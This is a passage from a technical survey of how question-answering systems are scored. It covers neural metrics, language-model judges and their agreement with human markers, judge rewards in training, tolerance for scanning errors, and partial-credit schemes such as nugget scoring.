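*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests neural scores on noise. Five models wrote 12,500 code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. The paper compares the scores of these comments with those of random tokens, drawn either from the models' whole vocabulary or from the surrounding code. BERTScore and BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, gave overlapping scores to noise and real comments. Katzy and colleagues then tried dozens of other underlying models and fitted the best cut-offs for each, but with some models the scores still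 separated noise from real text no better than random guessing. Tokens from the surrounding code were harder to detect than tokens from the whole vocabulary. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which only count overlap, gave most of the noise a score near 0.

Katzy and colleagues tested comments on code, and their noise was gibberish rather than words with one misread letter. They wanted the score to fall when the text became nonsense, while someone marking answers from scans wants it to stay high when "Mousson" becomes "Moussou". A score that barely reacts to noise would do well on misspelt answers, but it would probably barely react to a wrong answer such as "Wyss" either, so high scores for misspelt answers are a good sign only if wrong answers still score low.

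Measuring how a comparator handles scanning errors would take fairly little work. With the paired passages in MultiOCR-QA, a researcher could find the reference answers that the scanner damaged, submit the damaged strings as candidates, and count how many the comparator accepts. Doing the same with damaged wrong answers from the same passages would give the false acceptance rate. Most of the labels would need no manual work, but someone would still have to remove the damaged references where the misreading has made the answer wrong, such as "fence" for "sense".

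## Can a language model be trusted to mark the answers?

A trained comparator does best on answers like the ones it learned from, which were nearly all cleanly spelled. A large general-purpose language model needs no special training. The researcher gives it the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, explains in ordinary words what counts as correct, and asks whether the candidate is correct. The best models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Their mistakes depend on how the prompt words the rules, whether the reference is right and complete, and probably how badly a scanner has damaged the text.

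### The instructions

Marking with a judge takes four steps:

1. A program fills in a fixed prompt with the question, the references and the candidate.
2. The model replies with a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect".
3. The program turns the verdict into 1 or 0, and combines the verdicts if several judges marked the answer.
4. The average over all questions is the system's score.

*SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers, uses a very short prompt for the judge. The judge must accept an answer that means the same as the reference, and reject one that contradicts it, leaves out required information, introduces a substantive error or doesn't answer the question.

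Wan and colleagues, who trained a web-searching agent, use a much longer prompt with twelve rules. Under these rules, the judge should allow synonyms, reordering and minor typos, treat 1 km and 1000 m as equal, and accept abbreviations and alternate spellings of names. It should ignore extra text unless it contradicts the reference. It should reject an answer that hedges with "maybe" or "I think", and it must not try to answer the question itself.

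Either prompt would rescue most of the correct answers that exact match rejects, such as "0.5–1.4 m" for "50–140 cm". They differ on less tidy answers. Suppose again that the reference is "Mayor Mousson", that Mousson was not in fact born in Lisbon, and that the judge follows its instructions to the letter:

| Candidate | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor Mousson, I think | no rule about hedging | reject |
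| Mayor Moussou | no rule about spelling | accept as a minor typo |
| Mayor Mousson, who was born in Lisbon | reject, if the judge knows it is false | accept, because the reference doesn't mention his birthplace |

The judge's score therefore depends on the prompt, just as exact match depends on the normaliser. The last row matters most for chatbots, which often add extra information. The long prompt lets through any false addition on a subject that the reference doesn't cover. The short prompt instructs the judge to catch such additions, but here that works only if the judge has learned where Mousson was born.

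### Agreement with people

Raw agreement flatters a judge when most answers are right, because two markers who accept nearly everything will mostly agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Yu and colleagues compared their automatic verdicts with human ones on 200 randomly chosen answers. The two agreed on 184 (92.0%), and kappa was 0.802. That kappa implies chance agreement of about 60%, which is what two markers would get if each accepted about 72% of the answers at random. With only 200 answers, the true agreement rate could be from about 88% to 96%.

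*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared how 54 models and three trained raters marked 1,994 answers. Four language models had written the answers in free text, in response to questions about Wikipedia passages, technical support, company documents and similar material. The raters marked each answer as right, partly right or wrong, and the average kappa between two raters was 0.801. Only five models had a higher kappa with the raters. In descending order, they were Mixtral 8x22B (0.813), Gemma-3 27B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4.5 and Bagel 34B.

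Han and colleagues put 27 of the 54 judges in their top tier, but that tier includes judges up to about one standard deviation below the human average. Their list has a judge with a kappa of 0.765, which is still close to human agreement and probably good enough for most benchmarks.

Several studies from earlier sections report plain agreement instead, and the figure depends on what the judge had to mark:

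| Study | Kind of answer | Verdicts checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | answers from 15 text benchmarks | 3,212 | 97.5% |
| Sok and colleagues | short answers in four languages | 200 | 93% |
| *ListQA* | single items from lists | 3,313 | 92.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | short answers about scientific papers | 200 | 92.0% |
| Balamurali and Cheng | long answers from chat models | 3,000 | 83.6% |
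| *MSI-Bench* | answers from voice systems | 869 | 83% |

The 83% for voice systems is about as good as anyone could expect, since the human raters agreed with each other on only 79% of decisions. The 83.6% for GPT-4o on long chat answers leaves more room for improvement.

High agreement with human marks is stronger evidence that a judge can be trusted than high correlation. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that marks every answer about 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human marks could be 0.95, while its agreement, measured by kappa, would be 0.45. That judge would rank systems correctly but under-score all of them, which is also the complaint about exact match.

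### Do several judges help?

Some models favour whichever answer comes first in the prompt. The scoring method that Han and colleagues tested therefore averages two verdicts on each answer, one with the reference first and one with the candidate first.

Yu and colleagues use five models as judges: DeepSeek-V4, Gemini-3, GPT-5, Claude-4.6 and Qwen3-235B. An answer is correct if at least three of them accept it. This limits the effect of one judge being unusually strict or favouring answers from its own developer's models, several of which are on the benchmark.

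The 92% agreement suggests that the panel prevents fewer mistakes than it appears to. If each judge were wrong on 8% of answers and their mistakes were independent, a majority of the five would be wrong on only about 0.5%. For the majority to be wrong on 8%, each independent judge would have to be wrong on about 23%, which is far worse than good judges usually do. So the five models probably make many of the same mistakes, or some of the 16 disagreements were mistakes by the human annotators, and adding more judges would fix neither problem.

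### From accepting too much to rejecting too much

Early judges accepted long answers too easily. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues examined 47 long answers that contained unsupported claims. An InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of them, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

More recent evidence suggests that judges mostly err the other way, by rejecting correct answers. Nearly all the mistakes Sok and colleagues found in their judge's verdicts were of this kind. Wan and colleagues compared two Google models, Gemini Flash and the cheaper Flash-Lite, on 1,176 answers and examined all 28 cases where the verdicts differed. In 24 of these, one of the models had rejected a correct answer. In the other four, Flash-Lite had accepted a wrong one.

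In Balamurali and Cheng's figures, GPT-4o accepts 82% of correct answers and 13% of wrong ones. With 73% of the answers correct, its score would be 0.73 × 0.82 + 0.27 × 0.13, or about 63%, which is ten points below human marking. That is a large gap, because people often treat a language model's marks as the truth when they test other scores.

These studies don't show that judges have stopped accepting unsupported claims. Kamalloo and colleagues' 47 answers were a hard set, but GPT-4 still misjudged 9 of them, nearly one in five. Most of the answers in the newer studies are short and leave little room for invention.

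### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

A language model used as a judge has often learned the answer in training. That helps when the candidate is a synonym of the reference, but it can also lead the model to mark the candidate against what it learned instead of against the reference. Wan and colleagues forbid this in their prompt, which is sensible if the references are good.

Many reference answers are wrong or incomplete. Wan and colleagues had a language model check their question-answer pairs for unclear questions, wrong references and correct answers missing from the list. This check removed 62% of their original training questions, which came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and a third set. One question asked where in Thailand the film *The Beach* was shot. The reference was the island of Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and a national park. A judge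 that sticks to the reference would have to reject "Phuket", while one that uses its own knowledge would accept it but would also sometimes accept a wrong answer because that knowledge is mistaken.

The filter may have been too strict, since a language model applied it and dropped any pair it was unsure about. But Wan and colleagues cleaned their test questions the same way, so their judges probably had an easier job than they would have had on the original benchmarks.

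The rule against answering the question doesn't always work either. One of Wan and colleagues' examples is a question about how many states a simple computing machine has, where the reference is the letter "D" and the candidate is "4". They list this as a correct answer that F1 wrongly rejected. The judge could look up D if the question listed the options. Otherwise, it could accept "4" only by working out the answer itself.

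### Using a judge to train a system

Scoring mistakes do more damage when the score is also the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers, gets a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. *DeepResearcher* (2025), a system for training web-searching agents, used token F1 as the reward because its reference answers were short, and gave −1 to any output in the wrong format.

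Wan and colleagues' base agent also learned from F1. Their training method has the agent attempt each question eight times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. This invented example uses the composer born on 2 June 1943, and shows each attempt's reward minus the average:

| Attempts | Answer | F1 | F1 minus average | Judge | Judge minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 June 1943 | 1.00 | +0.42 | 1 | +0.75 |
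| 4 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1950 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.25 |

Training with F1 makes the wrong date slightly more likely, while training with a judge makes it less likely. The F1 problem partly corrects itself. Once "1950" has disappeared and every attempt is either right or one day out, the average score is above the wrong date's 0.67, so training starts to make that date less likely. F1 therefore slows learning more than it misdirects it, at least for answers like this one. This correction doesn't help correct answers that F1 scores 0, because they score no higher than a wild guess.

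Wan and colleagues replaced F1 as the training reward with verdicts from Gemini Flash-Lite, and scored the trained agents with a stronger judge that cost five times as much. In their learning curves, the judge-trained agents scored well above the F1-trained ones, but they give exact accuracies only for several changes combined. The base agent answered 61.4% of the test questions from ten benchmarks correctly. With the judge's rewards, a different training algorithm and cleaner, better-chosen questions, it reached 69.9%, so the new reward accounts for some part of that 8.5-point gain. Letting the agent recover from formatting errors at test time raised accuracy to 71.1%.

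The design is partly circular, because a judge also set the final score. Flash and Flash-Lite agreed on 97.62% of the 1,176 answers, which Wan and colleagues take as evidence that cheap judges are good enough. But the two models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. An agent trained on Flash-Lite's marks will also tend to get credit from Flash for answers that both wrongly accept, while an F1-trained agent had no chance to learn what either model accepts. Having people mark a few hundred final answers from each agent would show how much of the gain is real. Most of it probably is, since few of the disagreements were wrong acceptances.

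Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, took a milder view of F1. They trained a small model to list the possible readings of an ambiguous question about a passage, with an answer to each. They considered F1 less reliable than a judge for final scoring, but found it much faster and effective as a training signal. Their model's answers come from a passage, where F1 is least misleading, while Wan and colleagues' agent could take its wording from anywhere on the web. Saparina and Lapata's final judge, Qwen3 4B, is also the model they started training from, so its scores may be biased towards the trained model's answers.

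### Cost, and what happens when the judge changes

Speed matters because training requires so many comparisons. Saparina and Lapata generated 16 responses to each question, each with up to five answers to compare with up to four references, which makes as many as 320 comparisons per question. F1 can be computed for all of them almost instantly, while a language model would have to process every pair.

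Panels of judges are expensive even without training. Yu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,623 questions in four settings, with five judges for each answer, or as many as 454,000 verdicts. Cheaper judges help, and Wan and colleagues saw no clear difference when they replaced Flash-Lite with GPT-5-Nano, which costs half as much for input text.

Judge models also change, and a newer one does not always match human marks more closely. Han and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's marks and the average human mark. It was 0.874 for GPT-4.5 and 0.862 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.809 for the chat version of GPT-5. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation of all 54 models, 0.880, while the later Llama 4 Maverick had 0.802. These models are old by now, and the strongest current ones may do better.

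A research group that upgrades its judge halfway through a project will therefore see scores move even if its systems haven't changed. If a company retires a model it hosts, nobody can reproduce the old scores. Judges with public weights avoid this problem, and four of the five judges that beat the human baseline have public weights.

### Languages with little written text

A judge can compare two answers only if it knows the language well. Aji and Cohn doubt that their judge is reliable in the smaller languages of Indonesia, and their data shows one reason for caution. Javanese has a formal and a casual register that use many different words. "Me" is *kula* in formal speech and *aku* among friends. They had translators put the same sentences into both registers. The formal version used 3,621 distinct words and the casual version 3,756, and the two shared only 2,130.

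If the reference is in casual Javanese and a system answers politely, the judge has to know both registers to see that the answers match. Polite Javanese is much rarer online, so a judge could reject more correct answers in it than in casual Javanese, and the system would seem to understand polite speech less well. As with scanned text, only marking by native speakers could show whether the lower score comes from the judge or the system.

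### "Moussou": a misreading or another man?

Wan and colleagues' examples give a little evidence that a judge can tell a spelling slip from a different name. Their judge, Gemini Flash, apparently accepted "Akela" for "akele" and "Eddie Redmayne" for "eddieredmayne", but rejected "Laurel McGraw Wagner" for "Lauren McGraw Wagner". Akela and Redmayne are famous, though, and a judge trained on text about them can recognise the slip. Its training text probably included nothing about a Swiss mayor called Mousson, so it may not recognise a misspelling of that name.

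For an obscure name, the right verdict depends on how damaged the text is. If a candidate is one letter away from the reference, either the system found the right person and copied a misreading, or it named someone else with a similar name. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system finds the right name 70% of the time and that one in 500 of its wrong answers is a single letter away from the reference.

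If one character in twenty is wrong, a seven-letter name has exactly one wrong letter with probability 7 × 0.05 × 0.95^6, or 0.26. The probability of a misreading of the correct name is then 0.7 × 0.26 = 0.18, while the probability of a different name that looks similar is 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0006. The judge should accept "Moussou", because the odds are about 300 to 1 in favor of a misreading. If the text is clean and the system misspells one name in 2,000 by itself, the probability of a misreading is only 0.00035, and a different name is more likely by nearly two to one.

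Years are harder. Wrong years are often close to the right one, so suppose that a third of them differ in a single digit. A four-digit year has exactly one wrong character with probability 0.17 at the same level of damage, which gives 0.12 for a misreading and 0.10 for a real mistake. Even in badly scanned text, a judge that sees "1944" for "1943" is close to tossing a coin. (If the scanner produced "l943", with a letter for the first digit, the slip would be obvious.)

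A general instruction to allow minor typos, like the one in Wan and colleagues' prompt, is probably too lenient on clean text and gives no guidance about digits. Telling the judge that the text came from a scanner, and roughly how bad the scan is, would help.

*MathDoc* (Zhou, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) builds tolerance for scanning errors into its evaluation, but uses it to locate questions rather than to mark answers. The benchmark tests how well models transcribe photographed mathematics exams, many of them creased or covered in handwriting. A language model finds where each question begins and ends in the transcript, and is supposed to do so despite common OCR errors. In one example, a transcript has reduced the solution set "−2 < x < 3" to "x < x < 3" and dropped a term from the inequality, and the language model still matches it to the right question.

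That much tolerance makes sense for finding a question but is far too lenient for marking one, since nobody could solve the damaged version. Zhou and colleagues use edit distance for the marking. The same split would suit short answers. A judge could decide whether "Moussou" means the right man, and edit distance could measure how badly the name is spelled, so that misspellings and wrong answers are scored separately.

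None of this measures how often a judge marks misspelt names correctly, and there seems to be no direct test. The damaged references from MultiOCR-QA would work equally well for testing a judge or a trained comparator. A useful test would run the judge with and without a note that the text was scanned, and would include real names that differ by one letter, such as Lauren and Laurel.

A judge with access to the source can check the answer instead of guessing. If the raw scan has "Moussou" where the corrected text has "Mousson", the system copied a misreading. If "Moussou" appears elsewhere in the document as another man's name, the answer is probably wrong. The same check works for "1944", which knowledge of mayors or calendars could not settle.

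## How much credit does a partly right answer deserve?

Once a judge has decided that "Moussou" is the right man with one letter wrong, it still has to give the answer a mark. Exact match and many judges allow only 1 or 0. Graded scores allow marks in between, which could measure the share of required facts that the answer gives, how useful the answer is to the person who asked, or how close its wording is to the reference.

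These can disagree badly. Suppose a patient asks how much of a medicine to take and how often, and the reference is "5 mg twice a day":

| Candidate | Facts right | Use to the patient | Token F1 | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg every twelve hours | 2 of 2 | full | 0.44 | 0 |
| 5 mg | 1 of 2 | some | 0.67 | 0 |
| 50 mg twice a day | 1 of 2 | worse than no answer | 0.75 | 0.94 |

F1 ranks the three answers in reverse order of usefulness, and ANLS gives a nearly perfect score to an answer that states an overdose. Counting correct facts works better, but it gives the last two answers the same score because each gets one fact right.

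### Why token F1 is not a partial-credit scale

Token F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer leaves words out, which Bulian and colleagues say gives the false impression that it measures how correct an answer is. When they sorted their rated pairs by F1, they found a sizeable share of equivalent answers at every level above 0. Their paper is inconsistent about the size of that share. In one place they say that the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers is similar at all non-zero scores, and in another that almost all answers above 0 were equivalent. Either way, a score of 0.6 doesn't mean an answer is twice as correct as one that scores 0.3.

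Suppose, as a made-up example, that 80% of the answers that share any word with the reference are equivalent to it, regardless of their F1. A system whose answers all score 0.3 and one whose answers all score 0.6 would then both be right 80% of the time, but the second would have twice the F1.

F1 carries some information at the bottom of the scale, because the vast majority of the answers that raters called completely different shared no words with the reference. Above 0, F1 can rank a worse answer over a better one. One question asks what, in the most basic sense, a Turing machine emulated, and the reference is "a computer". Bulian and colleagues consider "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer" more informative than the reference, but its F1 is 0.25. On another question, the raters rejected the answer "June" where the reference was "every June", but its F1 is 0.67.

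### Binary or graded marks

Binary marks are easy to interpret, since a score of 70 means that 70 answers in 100 are right. But a graded average of 0.5 could mean that half of the answers are fully right and the rest wrong, or that all of them are half right.

People also apply binary marks consistently. In Bulian and colleagues' data, raters were unanimous on more than 88% of the pairs that several of them judged. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when raters always agree, was 0.84. Han and colleagues' three raters, who could also give half marks, had an alpha of 0.79 despite training on worked examples and a pilot of 350 answers. The two studies used different kinds of answers, so the difference in alpha may not be due to the marking scale.

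A researcher who marks each answer right or wrong can still report why they rejected an answer. With ratings like Bulian and colleagues', they can count omissions and misleading additions separately.

Binary marks work less well when an answer can be partly right. List questions, such as "who dies in the lost city of z", were one of the main sources of disagreement between Kamalloo and colleagues' two markers. If four characters die and an answer names two, neither "right" nor "wrong" describes it well. The same is true of an answer that covers only some parts of a question, or gives only the year of a date.

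### The "inexact" label

From 2002, TREC's question-answering contest asked systems for the answer alone, not a passage containing it, and its assessors labeled each response correct, unsupported, inexact or wrong. An unsupported response gave a correct answer but cited a document that didn't support it. An inexact response added extra words to a correct answer or left out part of it.

Only "correct" responses counted towards the main score, so inexact answers earned nothing, though they were labelled separately from wrong ones. The label doesn't show whether an answer has too much text or too little. "Mayor Mousson, who read the report" and "Mayor Mouss" would both be labelled inexact, although the first is just wordy and the second might come from a torn page.

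### Counting required facts

Longer answers need a finer count. TREC now runs contests in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. As Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, explain, systems in the 2025 contest answered 105 requests, each in at most 400 words. The marking works like this:

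1. Extract the facts that a good answer should contain from the relevant documents. These facts are called nuggets.
2. Label each nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential.
3. Decide whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

*Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026) describes two ways of turning these labels into a score. The lenient score counts every nugget. The strict score counts only the vital ones, and typically gives no credit for one that the answer supports only partly.

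The nugget score is mainly a share of facts, but the vital and okay labels also bring in usefulness, because someone has to decide which facts the asker needs. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared the judgments of people and language models on 56 topics from the 2024 contest. People called fewer nuggets vital than the language models did. The language models chose "partly supported" much more often, apparently for some answers that people would have counted as full support. Each time that happens, the system loses credit for a whole nugget under the strict score, or half a nugget under a lenient score that gives half marks for partial support.

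A nugget score also ignores false additions, because it only checks whether the required facts are there. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) therefore combines nugget coverage with sentence support, which depends on whether the cited documents back up each sentence. It reports the harmonic mean of the two as F1, using the same formula as token F1 but counting facts and sentences instead of words. Lists are still a weak point, because any one accepted answer to a nugget earns full credit for it.

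Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues scored answers to questions about HIV care using entity-level F1 with synonym sets. This method resembles nugget counting because it compares medical terms, but it counts every term in the answer, not only the required ones, which lowers the scores of long answers. On one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right diagnosis, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, explained its reasoning, and scored 0.20.

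### References at several levels of detail

A date given to the year is correct but less informative than the full date. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, score those two properties separately. Each question has several sets of reference answers, ordered from the most detailed to the least. For the location of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, these could be "Barbican Centre", "London" and "UK". An answer is accurate if it matches any level. If the most detailed level it matches is number i, then

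informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

With λ = 0.5, the three levels are worth 1, 0.61 and 0.37, while with λ close to 0 they are all worth about 1. Whoever sets λ is judging how useful the answer "London" is to someone who wanted the building.

Yona and colleagues had a language model write the coarser answers for 12,452 questions, using descriptions from the WikiData database. In a check of 124 questions, every answer was true, but some were useless. For a question about which music label represents a singer, one reference answer was "a music label".

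Accepting coarser answers made little difference at first, because language models tend to give precise answers even when they are unsure. ChatGPT gave three different days in 1958 when asked when Mark Bils was born, all of them wrong. Yona and colleagues then had models answer several times and report only what the answers had in common, which in this case was "1958". This raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average.

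The matching is the weak point because it still uses token F1 with a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, "May 1958" would count as accurate against the reference "1958" (F1 of 0.67), although Bils was born in December.

### Judges that give grades

A language model can also grade answers. In the two-verdict method that Han and colleagues tested, the model gives two verdicts, each 0 (wrong), 2 (partly right) or 4 (right), and the final mark is their average divided by 4. A final mark of 0.5 can mean two "partly right" verdicts or one "right" and one "wrong", so it doesn't show whether the model contradicted itself.

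*Setoka* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on questions about a synthetic person's calendar, messages and payments, and a judge marks most answers on a finer scale, anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge's instructions allow 0.7 to 0.9 for a mostly correct answer with minor formatting differences or harmless extra detail, 0.3 to 0.6 for one that misses important details, and up to 0.2 for a wrong or empty one. The judge can therefore mark down a correct answer for a harmless addition and still give some credit to an empty one.

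When Zeng and colleagues reran the tests, the median change in score was below 0.01. That shows the marks are repeatable, but not that 0.5 means half right, and they report no comparison with human marks. They also noted that always picking the middle of the scale when rating someone's personality may earn a system substantial marks without it knowing anything about the person, so they scored those questions by whether the system ranked the people correctly.

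Kyriazi and colleagues' study of Greek exams has clear examples of poor calibration. One question asked which word in a passage of Plato a pronoun refers to. The model named the wrong word and mistranslated the pronoun as "only". The judge gave the answer 0.25 on the grounds that it was incorrect but showed partial understanding of the passage. Another question asked for a synonym of "change" that would keep the meaning of a sentence about opening hours. The model answered with a Greek verb meaning "move", which looks like the correct word but changes the meaning, and got 0.50.

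The same judge could also be too harsh. In one problem, two children have 27 sweets between them, one gives some to the other, and the question asks how many each had at the start. The model answered 15 and 12, the correct numbers after the gift. The judge gave it 0 on the grounds that the numbers met none of the problem's conditions, but they meet two, since they add up to 27 and differ by three. The marking rules allow 0.50 for getting halfway, so the answer arguably deserved some credit, although the model showed no working.

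Marks for effort help weak systems most. If a system is right with probability A and each wrong answer gets e on average, its score is

A + (1 − A) × e

If every wrong answer got 0.25, systems with accuracies of 0.30 and 0.80 would score 0.475 and 0.85, and the gap between them would shrink from 50 points to 37.5. Kyriazi and colleagues say that wrong answers got this credit only occasionally. If one wrong answer in five got it, the average credit for a wrong answer, e, would be 0.05, the systems would score 0.335 and 0.81, and the gap would still be 47.5 points.

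### One question under three schemes

Suppose the question about the town council asks who read the report and on what date. The reference answer is "Mayor Mousson, on 4 March 1815", and both facts are vital. The table gives the marks under lenient nugget scoring, strict nugget scoring and the three-level scale that Han and colleagues' raters used, with token F1 for comparison. I assume that partial support earns half marks on the lenient score and that a wrong date earns nothing.

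| Answer | Lenient nuggets | Strict nuggets | Three-level mark | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor Mousson | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mayor Mousson, in 1815 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Mayor Mousson, on 5 March 1815 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Mayor Moussou, on 4 March 1815 | 1 or 0.5 | 1 or 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0.83 |

Only the lenient score gives any credit for the year. The three-level scale gives 0 to an answer that conflicts with the facts, so it is the only one that penalises the false date. The nugget scores count a false date the same as a missing one, so detecting the error would require a separate check of whether the source supports each sentence.

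The marks in the last row depend on whether the marker accepts "Moussou" as a misspelling. On the three-level scale, the answer gets 1 if the marker accepts it and 0 if not.

### When the source has lost part of the answer

Now suppose that a stain covers the day on the scanned page, so that only "March 1815" is legible. No reader could do better than "March 1815" from that page. A system could give that answer or guess a day:

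| Scheme | "March 1815" | "7 March 1815" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ANLS | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Three-level mark | 0.5 | 0 |
| References at several levels, matched exactly | accurate, less informative | wrong |

Exact match rewards guessing, since a guess has about a 1 in 31 chance of full marks and the honest answer has none. ANLS was designed for misread text, but it also rewards guessing because a wrong digit lowers the score less than a missing one. Token F1 happens to favour the honest answer here.

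"March 1815" deserves full credit if the score measures reading, but it is incomplete for someone who needs the full date. Yona and colleagues' scheme can reflect both by giving the answer full accuracy and reduced informativeness, provided that "March 1815" is among the references and the matching is strict. They tested the scheme on questions that models answered from memory, not on damaged pages.

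A system may also decline to answer. Zeng and colleagues count that as an error but report the share of questions answered next to the score. In their tests that share rose from 72% on the simplest questions to 93% on the most abstract ones, while the scores fell. If a system likewise answered more questions but scored lower on damaged pages, that would suggest it was guessing.

### Content and spelling in one number

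None of these graded schemes has a separate mark for transcription accuracy. Nugget scoring has no rule for a misspelt name, so the marker has to accept or reject it. References at several levels separate correctness from detail, but they don't separate it from spelling. The overlap score from *Spoken SQuAD* comes closest because it ignores spelling, but it doesn't work for systems that write their own answers.

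Some graded judges deliberately combine meaning and spelling in one score. Kyriazi and colleagues' rules for modern Greek give 0.75 to an answer with the right meaning and a slight spelling mistake. That suits a language exam, where spelling is part of what students have to learn. In a test on scanned documents, a system that finds every answer but gets one letter wrong each time would average 0.75 under these rules, and so would a system that gets three answers in four right and invents the rest. An archive could repair most of the first system's answers by checking them against a list of names, but it could not tell which of the second system's answers were invented. If the scans got worse, the first system's average could fall even though it was still finding every answer.
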